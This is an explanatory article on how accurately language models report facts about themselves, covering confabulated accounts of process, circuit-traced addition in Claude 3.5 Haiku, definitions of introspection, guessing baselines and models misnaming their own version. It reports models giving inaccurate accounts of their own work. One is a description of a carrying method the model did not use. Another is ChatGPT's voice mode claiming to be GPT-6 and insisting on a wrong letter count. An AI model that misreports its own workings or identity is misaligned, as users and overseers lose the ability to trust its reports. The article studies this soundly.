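# Plausible but imprecise answers when language models report facts about themselves

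## What a model's report about itself is and how it can be checked

People ask large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, how they reached an answer, which version they are and how sure they are. A self-report is any statement a model makes about its own workings, states, settings, abilities or past actions. Most self-reports read well. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and then describe its creative process. Gemini gave a six-step account, writing that it had jotted down phrases about elephants, pictured a herd on the savanna and chosen an AABB rhyme scheme, and that at the end it had "read the poem aloud several times", adjusting words until they felt right.

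Gemini cannot read its poems aloud before it sends them. It did not revise this one either, since this version did not work through drafts before answering. Parts of the account are accurate, such as the claim that the lines are rhyming couplets, but anyone could tell that by reading the poem. The rest is usually called confabulation, a sincere-sounding account produced without access to the fact it describes.

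Common knowledge about computers was enough to catch the false claim about reading aloud. Usually it isn't enough, and checking a report requires ground truth, meaning a fact about the model that someone has established independently of what the model says. This might be a setting an engineer chose, a log of the commands a program ran, or a pattern a researcher planted inside the network.

### How a model produces an answer

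A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The essay *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* gives the example of "Abraham", which may become two tokens. The model handles each token as a number. For each token, the network computes long lists of numbers, called activations, and updates them in a series of layers. Within each layer, a mechanism called attention copies information from earlier tokens into the current one. After the last layer, the network produces a probability for every possible next token. A separate piece of software, the sampler, draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

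A model reporting on itself cannot look up its temperature, the setting that controls how random each draw is, because the sampler sits outside the network. Its only route back to its processing of earlier tokens is attention, which returns a weighted average of extracted information, not a log of steps. When a model describes how it wrote a paragraph, it can therefore use only the paragraph itself and whatever attention carries over.

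### Where an answer about oneself can come from

Gemini's description of its creative process most likely came from its training text, which is full of writers explaining how they work. Comșa and Shanahan interpret the description as mimicry of human self-reports, with no relevant link to what had happened in the network. Training can also supply true statements. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) gives the example of a model that calls itself a transformer-based language model. This is correct, but the model can say it without inspecting its own architecture because it learned to do so in training.

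There is reason to think that training text accounts for much of what a model says about itself. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* points out that in the longest phase of training, a model learns to predict text that others wrote, in which "I" almost never refers to the model. Later phases reward replies that people like or answers that a program can verify. It is hard to see how examining its own activations would help a model in any of these phases. The essay grants that developers could probably build this ability by training for it deliberately.

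A model can also get facts about itself from its prompt. Chat services usually place a system prompt, which contains instructions from the developer, before the user's first message, and it often includes the model's name. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, asked the newest Claude and OpenAI models, without a system prompt, which model they were. They recognised their family but not their tier or version. When a chatbot gives its version correctly in an ordinary chat, the answer therefore probably comes from the system prompt.

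A model can also draw conclusions about itself from its earlier output. Lindsey mentions a model that notices it has been jailbroken, meaning that a user has bypassed its safety training, because its previous replies look odd. This inference may be sound and useful, but anyone with the transcript could make it. The same is true when a model guesses its temperature from how wild its last sentence was.

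The remaining source is the model's activations at the moment of answering. People usually use "introspection" to mean only reports that draw on these activations. Such a report is grounded, meaning that it depends causally on the internal fact it describes, so changing the fact would change the report.

A single reply can mix several of these sources, so transcripts can be misleading evidence. In one of Lindsey's trials, Claude Opus 4.1 correctly reported a pattern for "all caps" that Lindsey had planted in its activations, then added that the pattern seemed "overly intense". Lindsey could verify the detection and the topic but not the intensity, which may be an embellishment encouraged by the prompt's wording.

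Conversation alone cannot separate the sources of an answer, so an experimenter has to vary one and hold the others fixed. Removing the system prompt shows how much of an answer came from it. Giving the same transcript to a different model shows whether the visible text was enough to produce the answer. The most direct method is to alter the model's activations and leave every visible word unchanged. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) did this by disturbing the network's processing at one position in a text, or nowhere, and asking the model where the disturbance was, if there was one. If the answers change with the disturbance, the text cannot explain them, because it stayed the same.

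### Nearly right, and right for the wrong reason

Some self-reports are broadly correct but wrong in detail. Variengien's models, for example, were right about being a Claude or a ChatGPT but wrong about which Claude or ChatGPT they were. A lenient grader would mark these answers correct, so the score depends heavily on how specific the experimenter's question is.

Other reports are correct only because the model's default guess happened to be right. A model that habitually denies noticing anything odd about its own processing will be right whenever nothing odd is happening. Models can also have default answers to open questions. One variant of Claude Opus 4 sometimes claimed to detect a planted concept when Lindsey had planted none, and the words it named most often were "apple" and "elephant". If "apple" had been the planted word on one of those trials, the same answer would have looked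 like a successful detection.

Other reports are correct because the model inferred them from visible evidence, like Gemini's remark about its rhyme scheme. These can be reliable, and for many purposes a user need not care how the model arrived at them. But they don't show whether the model has access to its internal states, and they are wrong when the visible evidence is misleading.

The lucky guesses yield to arithmetic. The guessing baseline is the share of correct answers that a fixed or default guess would earn without any access to the fact. Suppose an experimenter runs 100 trials, and in 80 of them the true answer to "Did anyone interfere with your processing?" is no. A model that always says no scores 80%, which sounds respectable and is worth nothing. A simple correction rescales the score so that guessing earns 0 and perfection earns 1:

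corrected score = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

For the model that always says no, this gives (0.80 − 0.80) / 0.20 = 0. A model with 85% accuracy scores 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25, a quarter of the way from the baseline to perfect accuracy. With a baseline of 50%, the same accuracy would give a score of 0.70, so an accuracy figure is nearly impossible to interpret without its baseline.

Good experiments deal with this in their design. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* scores undisturbed and disturbed trials separately, so a model that always answers "none" fails every trial of the second sort. Nie (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested what models know about dated American economic facts, where it often pays to guess the commonest outcome, or that a figure will stay where it was. Nie's controls against such guesses held chance accuracy near 0.27. GPT-5 answered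 76% of the controlled questions correctly, which the formula turns into about 0.67. (That figure measures GPT-5's knowledge of the economy. Whether it could tell which facts it knew is a different question.)

A model with a corrected score of zero may still have relevant information. In an experiment that *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* discusses, Bai and colleagues (2025) had ten models write equal numbers of sample texts and then asked each model which texts were its own. Only 10% of the texts came from any one model, so a model that always answered no would have scored 90%. No model beat chance. But if a model found real traces of its own style in a text and raised its estimate from 10% to 40%, its best answer would still be no. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no would have captured that change.

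### What counts as introspection

Comparison with a baseline can show that a model's report about itself is more accurate than guessing. Whether the model produced the report by introspection depends on how introspection is defined, and researchers disagree about that.

Under what Comșa and Shanahan call a lightweight definition, a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. The model's account of how it wrote the poem doesn't qualify, because nothing suggests that the writing process caused the account. A model that correctly judges its temperature from a sentence it has just written does qualify, because the temperature shaped the sentence and the sentence shaped the judgement. Comșa and Shanahan accept this even though the causal chain runs through text anyone can read. Their definition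 matches one family of philosophical accounts, on which people understand themselves by applying to their own behaviour the same theory of mind they use on others, but they take no stand on whether those accounts are right about people.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that the lightweight definition of introspection is far too broad. In their example, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person reads it and correctly reports a fever. Their body temperature caused the reading, which caused the report, so this is introspection under the lightweight definition, but hardly anyone would call it that.

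Song and colleagues propose that introspection should require privileged access, a way of learning about a system that the system has and an outsider lacks. In philosophy, *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains, the phrase describes the special relation people have to their own mental states, which many take to be especially secure or direct. For AI, Song and colleagues define introspection more practically, as any process that yields information about a system's internal states more reliably than any process that a third party without special knowledge of the situation could run with the same amount of computation or less. The process need not be infallible. A model would meet this definition if it could report something about its own configuration that an outsider could learn only by running a computationally intensive probe (a classifier trained to read a property from the activations).

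The clause about computing effort matters because, with enough computing power and full access to the network, an outsider could in principle work out anything the model could. On this view, introspection is useful because it would spare people that work. If a second model reading the same transcript can answer questions about the first just as well, asking the first model about itself gains nothing.

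Psychologists had studied much the same question in people decades earlier. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977) that people often have little or no access to the causes of their own choices and judgements, yet explain them confidently. In one of their experiments, passers-by in a store compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked directly whether it might have affected their choice, nearly everyone said no.

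Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their choices by consulting general ideas about what makes someone choose a thing. Sometimes those ideas are right, which makes the report right too, in a sense by luck. Their evidence included cases in which outside observers, asked to guess what had influenced someone, gave much the same answers as that person. Song and colleagues want the same comparison made for machines. Fluent but mistaken explanations are therefore not unique to language models, though models have an additional source of them because they are trained on text in which people constantly give such explanations.

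Evidence of privileged access can have another explanation. According to the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples, to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. It did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. A typical task was to predict the second letter of the name of the country the model would add to a list. The first model's greater accuracy looks like privileged access, but it may simply work out which country it would name and read off the letter, which *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) calls self-simulation. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* gives an everyday example. If you are asked whether you would say yes if someone asked you whether Lincoln was the 14th president, you think about Lincoln and don't need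 to think about your beliefs.

Other evidence for a self-advantage is weaker. When models judged whether sentences were grammatical, their judgements matched their own word probabilities no better than they matched those of similar models. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) therefore attributes most of the apparent advantage in that experiment to similarity between models. *Agentic Large Language Models* reasonably describes the results on privileged access as mixed.

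Lindsey's definition is the most demanding of the three, with four criteria. The first is accuracy. Grounding requires the report to depend causally on the state it describes, which the phrase "a transformer-based language model" does not. Internality requires the state to influence the report inside the network, not through words the model has already written. This excludes both the jailbroken model that reads its own odd replies and the temperature guess.

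Lindsey's fourth criterion, metacognitive representation, requires that the model represent the fact about its own state, something like "a thought about love", and that its report derive from that representation. The criterion excludes some reports that meet the other three. Suppose someone asks a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that push it towards the word "love". The model starts with "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes "love" the next word. The resulting sentence is accurate, grounded and internal, but nothing in the model registered that it was thinking about love before the word came out.

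Lindsey does not demonstrate such representations directly, and presents this as an important limitation. The indirect evidence depends on how the question is worded. If an experimenter asks whether the model notices any unexpected thought, pushing it towards "love" does not by itself produce a "yes". Some further step has to turn this disturbance into an answer, and that step would involve recognising the disturbance in some form, if only as something unusual. How much self-monitoring the step requires is open to dispute.

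The definitions part company on quite ordinary examples. Some of the verdicts below are the authors' own and others follow from their wording.

| Self-report | Causal link | Privileged access | Four criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I read the poem aloud" | Fails | Fails | Fails on accuracy |
| "I am a transformer-based language model" | Fails | Fails, since outsiders know it too | Fails on grounding |
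| A correct guess at temperature from the model's own text | Passes | Fails, since outsiders can do the same | Fails on internality |
| A correct prediction of its own answer by self-simulation | Passes | Passes if no outsider does as well as cheaply | Doubtful on metacognitive representation |
| "I am thinking about love", with the last word forced | Passes | Probably passes | Fails on metacognitive representation |

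So two researchers can agree on every number in an experiment and still disagree about whether the model introspected. Which definition of introspection is better depends on its purpose. Privileged access matters most when deciding whether to rely on a model's account of itself instead of an outside audit. Lindsey's fourth criterion is more relevant to whether anything in the network resembles self-awareness.

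Some philosophers would reject all three. Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, argues that introspection requires a lasting subject that has the states being introspected, and that current models have no such subject. On this account, a person who introspects can be wrong about what they feel but not about who is feeling it. But a model that judges its state from text could be judging another system's state on the same grounds. Comșa and Shanahan note a version of this problem, in which a model given the record of another model's conversation continues as though the earlier turns were its own. They partly avoid it by asking for the text and the self-report in a single response, which is a reasonable precaution but does not answer Zakharova's objection. Researchers can find out whether a particular self-report was right and what it depended on without settling that objection.

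### Why a result needs a model and a date

Comșa and Shanahan collected their Gemini responses between October and December 2024. When Song and colleagues tried to repeat the temperature test in June 2025, Google no longer offered those models through its API, so they had to use four others. The two papers disagree about temperature partly on conceptual grounds, so the substitution matters little for that dispute. But findings about "language models" are findings about particular models on particular dates, and often nobody can recheck them.

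Published work lags well behind the models people use. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) finds that, across 1,845 publications comparing language models, the models had a median age of 474 days when the results appeared online. More than two thirds of the 2026 publications evaluated models at least a year old. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, cites an April 2026 paper reporting that doctoral students outperformed "generative AI" on written exam questions. All of the AI's answers came from GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

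The delay matters because many findings do not carry over from one generation of models to the next. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, published in November, Queen and Zou (2026) reran 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend to the size of the effect across release dates and used it to estimate how much of the original effect remained at the end of September 2026. They called a finding expired if a fifth or less remained. By that standard, 22 of the 50 (44%) had expired, 17 (34%) had weakened, eight had persisted, and three had grown stronger. One of the expired findings came from a 2023 test in which 55% of the references ChatGPT supplied were fake. Recent models given the same prompts rarely invent any.

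None of the findings that Queen and Zou highlight tests a model's account of its own workings. The closest is that models acting as judges tend to favour their own output, a bias that has strengthened but involves no self-report. So the 44% cannot simply be applied to self-reports. The expired findings were mostly failures of capability, such as miscounting letters or losing facts in the middle of a long document, while structural limits tended to weaken without disappearing and quirks of preference and judgement tended to last. Wrong self-reports could belong to any of these groups. Better models should stop giving them if the cause is a lack of skill, but if a model lacks access to the fact in question, more skill may only improve its guesses.

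Models were still making at least one kind of wrong self-report in December 2026, when Variengien tested whether models, including Claude Fable 5.2, know their own version. For other kinds, it is sensible to name the system tested and date the claim, as *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) recommends for the whole field. An old result can remain the best evidence about the model tested, but it becomes misleading when someone rewrites it in the present tense as a claim about language models in general.

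## How it says it added two numbers

In March 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published two companion papers on what happens inside its models. In one example, the researchers worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024, adds 36 and 59, and then asked the model how it had done it. The model had correctly answered 95, but it described using the method children learn at school, which differs from the method the researchers found inside it.

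### How circuit tracing works

The ground truth comes from circuit tracing, a technique that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in detail in *Circuit Tracing*. In their view, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so a list of active neurons explains little. They therefore trained a second network, the replacement model, to reproduce the output of the original model's neurons using more interpretable units called features. A feature might respond to a particular word, or to numbers ending in 6. The largest replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, but training penalised feature activity, and on average only 235 were active at each token.

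For a given prompt, the researchers then draw an attribution graph, in which each active feature is a point and arrows show which features influence which. Each arrow has a size:

influence of A on B = activation of A × strength of the connection from A to B

Adding up the arrows that lead into B gives the total input that determines whether B becomes active. This simple sum works only because the researchers hold the model's attention fixed at its values for that prompt. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the points and arrows that contribute least to the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the points and reduces the explained behaviour by about 20%. The researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

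The graph describes the replacement model, which could compute the same answer differently from the original model. So the researchers suppress a group of features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

Addition suits this method because the labels are easy to check. Ameisen and colleagues ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where each feature was active. Each plot completely describes the feature's behaviour on these sums.

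### Two paths to 95

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph contains two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer. Features for the approximate size of each number feed a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which feeds one for "the sum is near 92". The other path uses only the last digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 feed a feature for that pair of endings, which feeds one for "the sum ends in 5".

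Neither path gives the answer by itself. But numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate that is off by less than five is enough to pick out the right one. An estimate of 92 is three away from 95 and seven away from 85. (Ameisen and colleagues actually divide the size path into a rougher and a finer one, so "two paths" is already a simplification.)

The feature for the pair 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table. The model needs such entries because a single feature can't reliably detect a sum directly from the two digits. For example, a feature for "the sum is 5" would have to be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 together contain the same digits in the same positions, so they give the feature the same total input, and it would also be active for at least one of them. An intermediate step that recognises particular combinations of digits avoids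 this.

The suppression experiments mostly fit the graph. When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model confidently answered 98, keeping the tens digit and ending in the digit that 9 + 9 would give. Suppressing the rough-size features disturbed the size path but not the last-digit path. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91.

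The model also uses the table entry outside arithmetic prompts. In the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found it active in a journal reference where the model had to predict the year of volume 36. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced the entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

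### What the model said

Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model for the sum in a chat, requesting a one-word answer, and followed up with "Briefly, how did you get that?" The model replied that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1" and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). The researchers also drew a graph for the answer 95 in this chat and found the same features as before, so the chat had not made the model switch to the school method.

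| Step | The model's explanation | The graph |
|---|---|---|
| Ones | 6 + 9 = 15 | The pair 6 and 9 leads to "ends in 5" |
| Carry | The 1 goes to the tens | No matching step |
| Tens | 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 | No sum of the tens; an estimate that the total is near 92 |
| Order | Ones first, then tens | Both paths at the same time |
| Result | 9 and 5 make 95 | "Near 92" and "ends in 5" together favour 95 |

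The explanation is partly right, because the 6 and the 9 do determine the last digit. But any textbook explanation of the sum would include that step, so getting it right isn't evidence that the model had access to its own processing.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learns the two skills. Training it to predict the answers to sums adjusts its connections in whatever way makes the right answer more likely, and the resulting method need not resemble a human one. The model learns to explain sums from other text, in which people describe how they add. When someone asks how it got 95, it produces the kind of explanation people give, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers relied on general ideas about why anyone chooses stockings.

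Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, is more cautious and says only that the mismatch "may reflect" this difference. The caution is justified because the chat graph traces the number 95, not the sentence about carrying. The explanation's origin is a plausible inference from what is known about training, but the experiment does not test it. One could test whether the explanation is grounded by suppressing "ends in 6", letting the model answer 98 and then asking how it got there. An explanation based on the visible text would have only the wrong total to draw on.

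### Do other studies find the same mechanism?

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, approached the question from the other end. They studied how three open models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, represent numbers before adding them. The activations for a number fitted a straight line combined with four circles, a shape they call a generalised helix. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. On a circle that repeats every T numbers, the number a sits at this angle:

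angle = 360° × a / T

To add two numbers, the model adds their angles, as if moving the hand of a clock. On the circle of ten, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°, ignoring full turns. These add up to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, the position of 5. On the circle of a hundred, the angles for 36 and 59 add up to 342°, the position of 95.

In GPT-J, attention brings the two numbers to the last token, mostly in layers 9 to 14. Layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. To check that the model uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave the model an addition problem with the wrong first number and replaced the activations for that number with a helix approximation of the right one. This restored the right answer about 86% as strongly as copying in the full activations did.

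The circle of a hundred could in principle do the addition alone. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an article by the interpretability company Goodfire, suggests that large circles are imprecise, so 17 is hard to tell from 16 or 18, and that small circles distinguish them. Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly combines a coarse estimate of the sum with a precise last digit, and Ameisen and colleagues regard the clock account as complementary to their own. However, the circles don't describe Haiku's features for sums that begin with a 9.

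*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), the paper on which Goodfire's article is based, shows that Llama 3.1 8B also uses its addition mechanism for dates. Asked which month comes six months after August, the model treats August as 8, computes 14 and converts that to February. Copying the internal result of 6 + 8 into an unrelated question about months also tends to produce "February". The mechanism includes 28 neurons in one layer, in groups that each handle one circle. But the researchers had to scale the circles up tenfold to change the model's answer through them alone, and Goodfire calls the account "compelling, but incomplete".

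The circles matter less in at least one newer model. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas et al., 2026) looked for the parts of a model's activations that control its answers to sums. The directions that best matched the circles accounted for 84% of that control in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 23% in Google's Gemma 4 12B. Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, but it seems to compute the whole answer before writing the first digit. When the researchers replaced part of its internal representation of a number with that of another number with the same first digit, the first digit stayed the same and the second changed to match the other number in 77.6% of cases.

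Models differ in how they add, so the study of Haiku doesn't represent all of them. *On the Biology* and the helix work both report that a model can get a two-digit sum right without adding column by column. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found separate circuits for each digit position, which is closer to the column method taught in school. It is still an open question whether anything inside these models serves as the carried 1.

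### Is the explanation really wrong?

Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph shows no carry, but the graph is an approximation. Lindsey and colleagues get a satisfying picture from about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the examples they publish are the successes. The replacement model reproduces the output of Haiku's neurons with an error of about 22%, and whatever it misses enters the graph as unexplained input. The graph also doesn't show why attention moves information from one place to another. The suppression experiments used the real model, so they are good evidence that the two paths exist, but they can't rule out other contributions.

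There is some evidence of carries in other models. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, trained probes on the open model Olmo 3 7B and could read from its activations whether a column received or passed on a carry. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) uses similar probes. But the digits determine the carry, so a probe may be able to predict it even in a model that never uses it.

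To find out whether Olmo uses the carry, Dalton copied activations between pairs of sums that differed in whether a column received one. Across 64 pairs, this never produced the answer that a changed carry should give. A more elaborate method, which learned what to copy, succeeded in 12.5% of cases at best. Dalton also points out that changing the circuits in *Modular Arithmetic* failed to adjust the carries properly. The methods may have caused these failures, but so far there is only weak evidence that a carry controls the answer.

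Carrying, or something equivalent, must matter more in longer sums. A rough size and a last digit can determine a two-digit answer, but not the middle digits of a twenty-digit one. The 36 + 59 graph does not show how Claude 3.5 Haiku handles these longer sums. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that on long additions, some models seem to make each carrying error independently of the others.

The other doubt is that the question may ask for a justification. Teachers ask "How did you get that?" to find out whether a pupil can justify an answer, and the model's reply is a correct justification. Likewise, someone who knows 7 × 8 by heart may explain it as 7 × 7 plus another 7. But the model described the steps in the past tense, as steps it had taken, so a user who wants to know what happened will take them as a report.

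This doubt does weaken Lindsey and colleagues' broader conclusion that Claude has no insight into its shortcuts. They wanted to know whether Claude could describe these shortcuts, but their question did not mention them, and they report one reply to one wording. A model asked to choose between "I carried the 1" and "I combined an estimate with the last digit" might do better, although it would be right half the time by guessing.

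### When the working comes first

In the chat, the explanation came after the answer, so it could not have helped produce it. If a model writes out its working first, it can use the written steps, through attention, to produce the answer, and "carry the 1" may then be a true description. Anthropic's researchers found features for the intermediate step, the square root of 64, when Claude worked out the square root of 0.64 in writing, but they found no sign of any calculation when it claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number.

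Dalton tested written carries by blocking Olmo's access to parts of its own working. Blocking the line that used a carry did little more damage than blocking a random line. Also blocking the previous line, where the model had worked out the carry, changed the digit being tested more often than blocking two random lines. The effect was clear only in the fully trained version of Olmo, and the blocking affected other digits too. Still, it suggests that Olmo's answers depended partly on the written carries.

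The closest later test to Anthropic's comparison uses multiplication. Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, had three open models do long multiplication on two-digit numbers, writing out two partial products and adding them. To test whether a model added the partial products it had written, they changed one by up to nine and checked whether the total changed to match. They then trained a probe on the results to tell from a model's activations whether its total came from the written numbers or from memory.

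The table below, calculated from their figures, counts working as coherent if the partial products add up to the final answer.

| Model | Coherent working | Total came from the working, when coherent | Total came from the working, all problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 82% | 71% | 66% |
| Gemma2-9B | 70% | 77% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 61% | 38% |

When the working was coherent, the models had therefore usually used it, but in about a quarter to two fifths of cases they had not. The last column gives a baseline for guessing. Someone who assumed that Qwen always used its working would be right 66% of the time, and seeing coherent working raises that only to 71%. Coherence is much more informative for Llama. The probe is right 83% to 91% of the time across the study's tasks and models, so small differences mean little.

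Hong and colleagues also tried to close the gap by rewarding models when their written reasoning matched what the probe detected. If models learn to do a task and to explain it separately, training could bring the two together by changing either one. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) focuses on the explanation and examines whether a model can learn to describe its own mechanisms and whether privileged access helps. In Hong and colleagues' multiplication task, the models changed how they did the task. They began to calculate the answer in the way they had written down, rather than learning to admit that they had recalled it.

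## Which model it is, what it knows and how it is built

A model's name, training cutoff date and number of layers are easier to establish than its method of addition, which researchers need special tools to find. The developer knows all three facts and often publishes them. Models still get them wrong, and when they answer correctly, it is often because someone gave them the information.

### Why a model doesn't simply know these things

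A model gets most of its knowledge of the world from the long first stage of training, in which it learns to predict other people's text. Shankar (2026) explains in *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs* that developers turn it into an assistant with a particular character only at the end. During the first stage, the finished assistant doesn't exist yet, so nobody has reviewed it or published its test scores, and the developer may not have settled its version number. But the training text contains a great deal about earlier models.

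Developers can teach a model its name in the last stage of training, but they often build several products from the same first stage. Shankar thinks that Anthropic's models from Claude Opus 4.7 to those of August 2026 all share a first stage, because their knowledge stops at about the same date, in late December 2025. Developers also make smaller models by training them to imitate a larger one, which is called distillation. Two related models may therefore have learned from nearly the same text, with little in it from which either could learn which model it is.

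Abilities come even later. A developer measures them once training is over, and the results don't flow back into the network.

Chat products use the system prompt to supply facts the model lacks. *Model Identity and Statelessness* explains that the prompt can give the model's name and the date its knowledge ends. Without such help, a model may not even give the right year. Sorting correct answers by whether a developer trained them in, the prompt supplied them or the model worked them out is therefore useful.

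### The family name

For the LessWrong post *who do llms self identify as*, the experimenter asked 190 models short questions such as "Who are you?" in eight languages, without a system prompt, and collected 320 answers from each model. Companies that host models sometimes add their own hidden prompt, so the experimenter checked for this by sending each host the single word "hi" and looking at how many tokens the host counted.

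About 60% of the models gave a wrong family name at least once. The median model did so in fewer than 1% of its answers, but the error rate across all answers was about 8%, so half the models produced nearly all the errors. An earlier sweep of 102 models, *Some models don’t identify with their official name*, includes some of the worst cases. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale gave another model's name 77% of the time, and Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did so 39% of the time.

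Most of the wrong answers were "ChatGPT" or "Claude". Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) found the same tendency in *Know Thyself?* when they asked models which model had written a given text. Models seem to default to naming one of these two for any question about which AI is involved.

Distillation is one popular explanation for wrong names. *Model Identity and Statelessness* treats the fact that DeepSeek used to call itself ChatGPT as a sign that the company had trained heavily on OpenAI's output. That explanation is plausible when a model consistently gives the same wrong name, as Kimi K2.5 does: when it misnames itself, it almost always says Claude. But Perceptron Mk1, another model in the larger sweep, gave a wrong name in 88% of its answers and used more than a dozen identities, which looks more like having no settled answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked in Chinese, called itself ChatGPT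 on one prompt and DeepSeek on another. The web now contains many examples of chatbots introducing themselves, and the language of a question can make one introduction more likely than another. A wrong name is therefore weak evidence of where a company got its training data.

A correct name is also weak evidence that a model has information about itself. An OpenAI model that calls itself ChatGPT could be right without any such information, because other companies' models give that answer by default. For a model with a rarer name, the default answer would nearly always be wrong, so if it consistently names itself correctly, it probably learned the name in training.

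*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) shows that training can change what a model says about its identity without changing its origin or design. Before the experiment, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-2B always said that it was Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba. Zhong then trained 60 copies on questions that were mostly about the model itself. Each copy rewarded its own answers with a score from 0 to 9, without being told what deserved a high score. The copies ended up claiming identities that ranged from Llama-3 to the Guardian Angel of China. Zhong calls this mostly a toy project, and the model is tiny.

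### Tier and version

The untrained Qwen correctly reported both its family and its version, so a developer can evidently train a model to report its version number. Anthropic and OpenAI seem not to have done this effectively, if at all, for their current models.

Variengien tested the latest models from both companies in December 2026 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Each model was asked "Which AI model do you think you are?" with no system prompt. It could make several guesses and give each a probability weight, and the weights didn't have to add up to one. This design is better than asking for a single name because even a slight tendency to identify as Opus 5.5 could show up as a little more weight on that name.

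The models recognised only which family they belonged to. A Claude model didn't know whether it was a Haiku, a Sonnet or an Opus, and couldn't tell Opus 5 from Opus 5.5. A hidden prompt from a host could hardly explain this result, since a prompt containing the model's name would have helped it answer. Such a prompt would be a problem for a study that found models well informed about themselves.

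When related models share a default guess about their identity, one can look much better informed than another. In *Claude Opus shows as "Claude Sonnet 4" when asked about model identity*, a post on Google's developer forum, the user ihssmaheel compared two Claude models in Google's coding program Antigravity. Sonnet 4.5 named itself correctly, while Opus 4.5 answered in several runs that it was Sonnet 4 and sometimes that it was Sonnet 3.5. The user concluded that models can identify themselves and that Antigravity must be routing or labelling Opus wrongly. But if both models tend to answer "Sonnet", Sonnet 4.5 will get its tier right whether or not it can identify itself. This tendency doesn't explain how Sonnet 4.5 got the "4.5", which may have come from a prompt or from training. The reply on the forum was that such answers are expected unless someone supplies the version.

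Users in this position often suspect the company has given them a cheaper model than the one they selected. In a second thread, *How can I know what model I'm actually using?*, the company officially denied any swapping and said that models inside products with long system prompts can invent identities and training dates. The model's answer can't settle whether a swap happened, because Opus can call itself Sonnet even without one.

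### When a product gives the wrong name

*ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026), a Futurism article from September 2026, describes a video in which ChatGPT's voice mode gave the wrong name for its underlying model. It told a content creator called Husk that the model was GPT-6 and that this was "pretty much" the smartest model available. Husk later asked how many times the letter e occurs in "seventeen", and it insisted on three, even after spelling out the word with all four.

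In a reply to Husk, an OpenAI employee said voice mode was still running on an older model, GPT-Live-1. That model can pass a question to a more powerful one, but it did not do so in the video.

Landymore does not say where the name GPT-6 came from. An older model's training data is unlikely to contain much about a newer one, so the name more likely came from OpenAI's instructions to the voice model or from Husk's own words. If it came from the instructions, the model repeated an error in how OpenAI had set up the product. The answer may also have been partly right, since the service could pass work to a stronger model.

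Products increasingly use more than one model in a conversation, so the question "which model are you?" may not have a single answer. When GPT-Live-1 delegates a question, two models are involved. Finding out which one produced a given sentence would require OpenAI's logs, or at least an employee who had seen them. Husk had only the employee's word, but that is much better evidence than what the voice said.

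### How capable it is

Variengien also asked models to estimate their own score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI calculates this index by combining results from 59 benchmarks and has published scores for 264 models. A model's own score can't be in its training text, because nobody could have calculated it before the model was trained.

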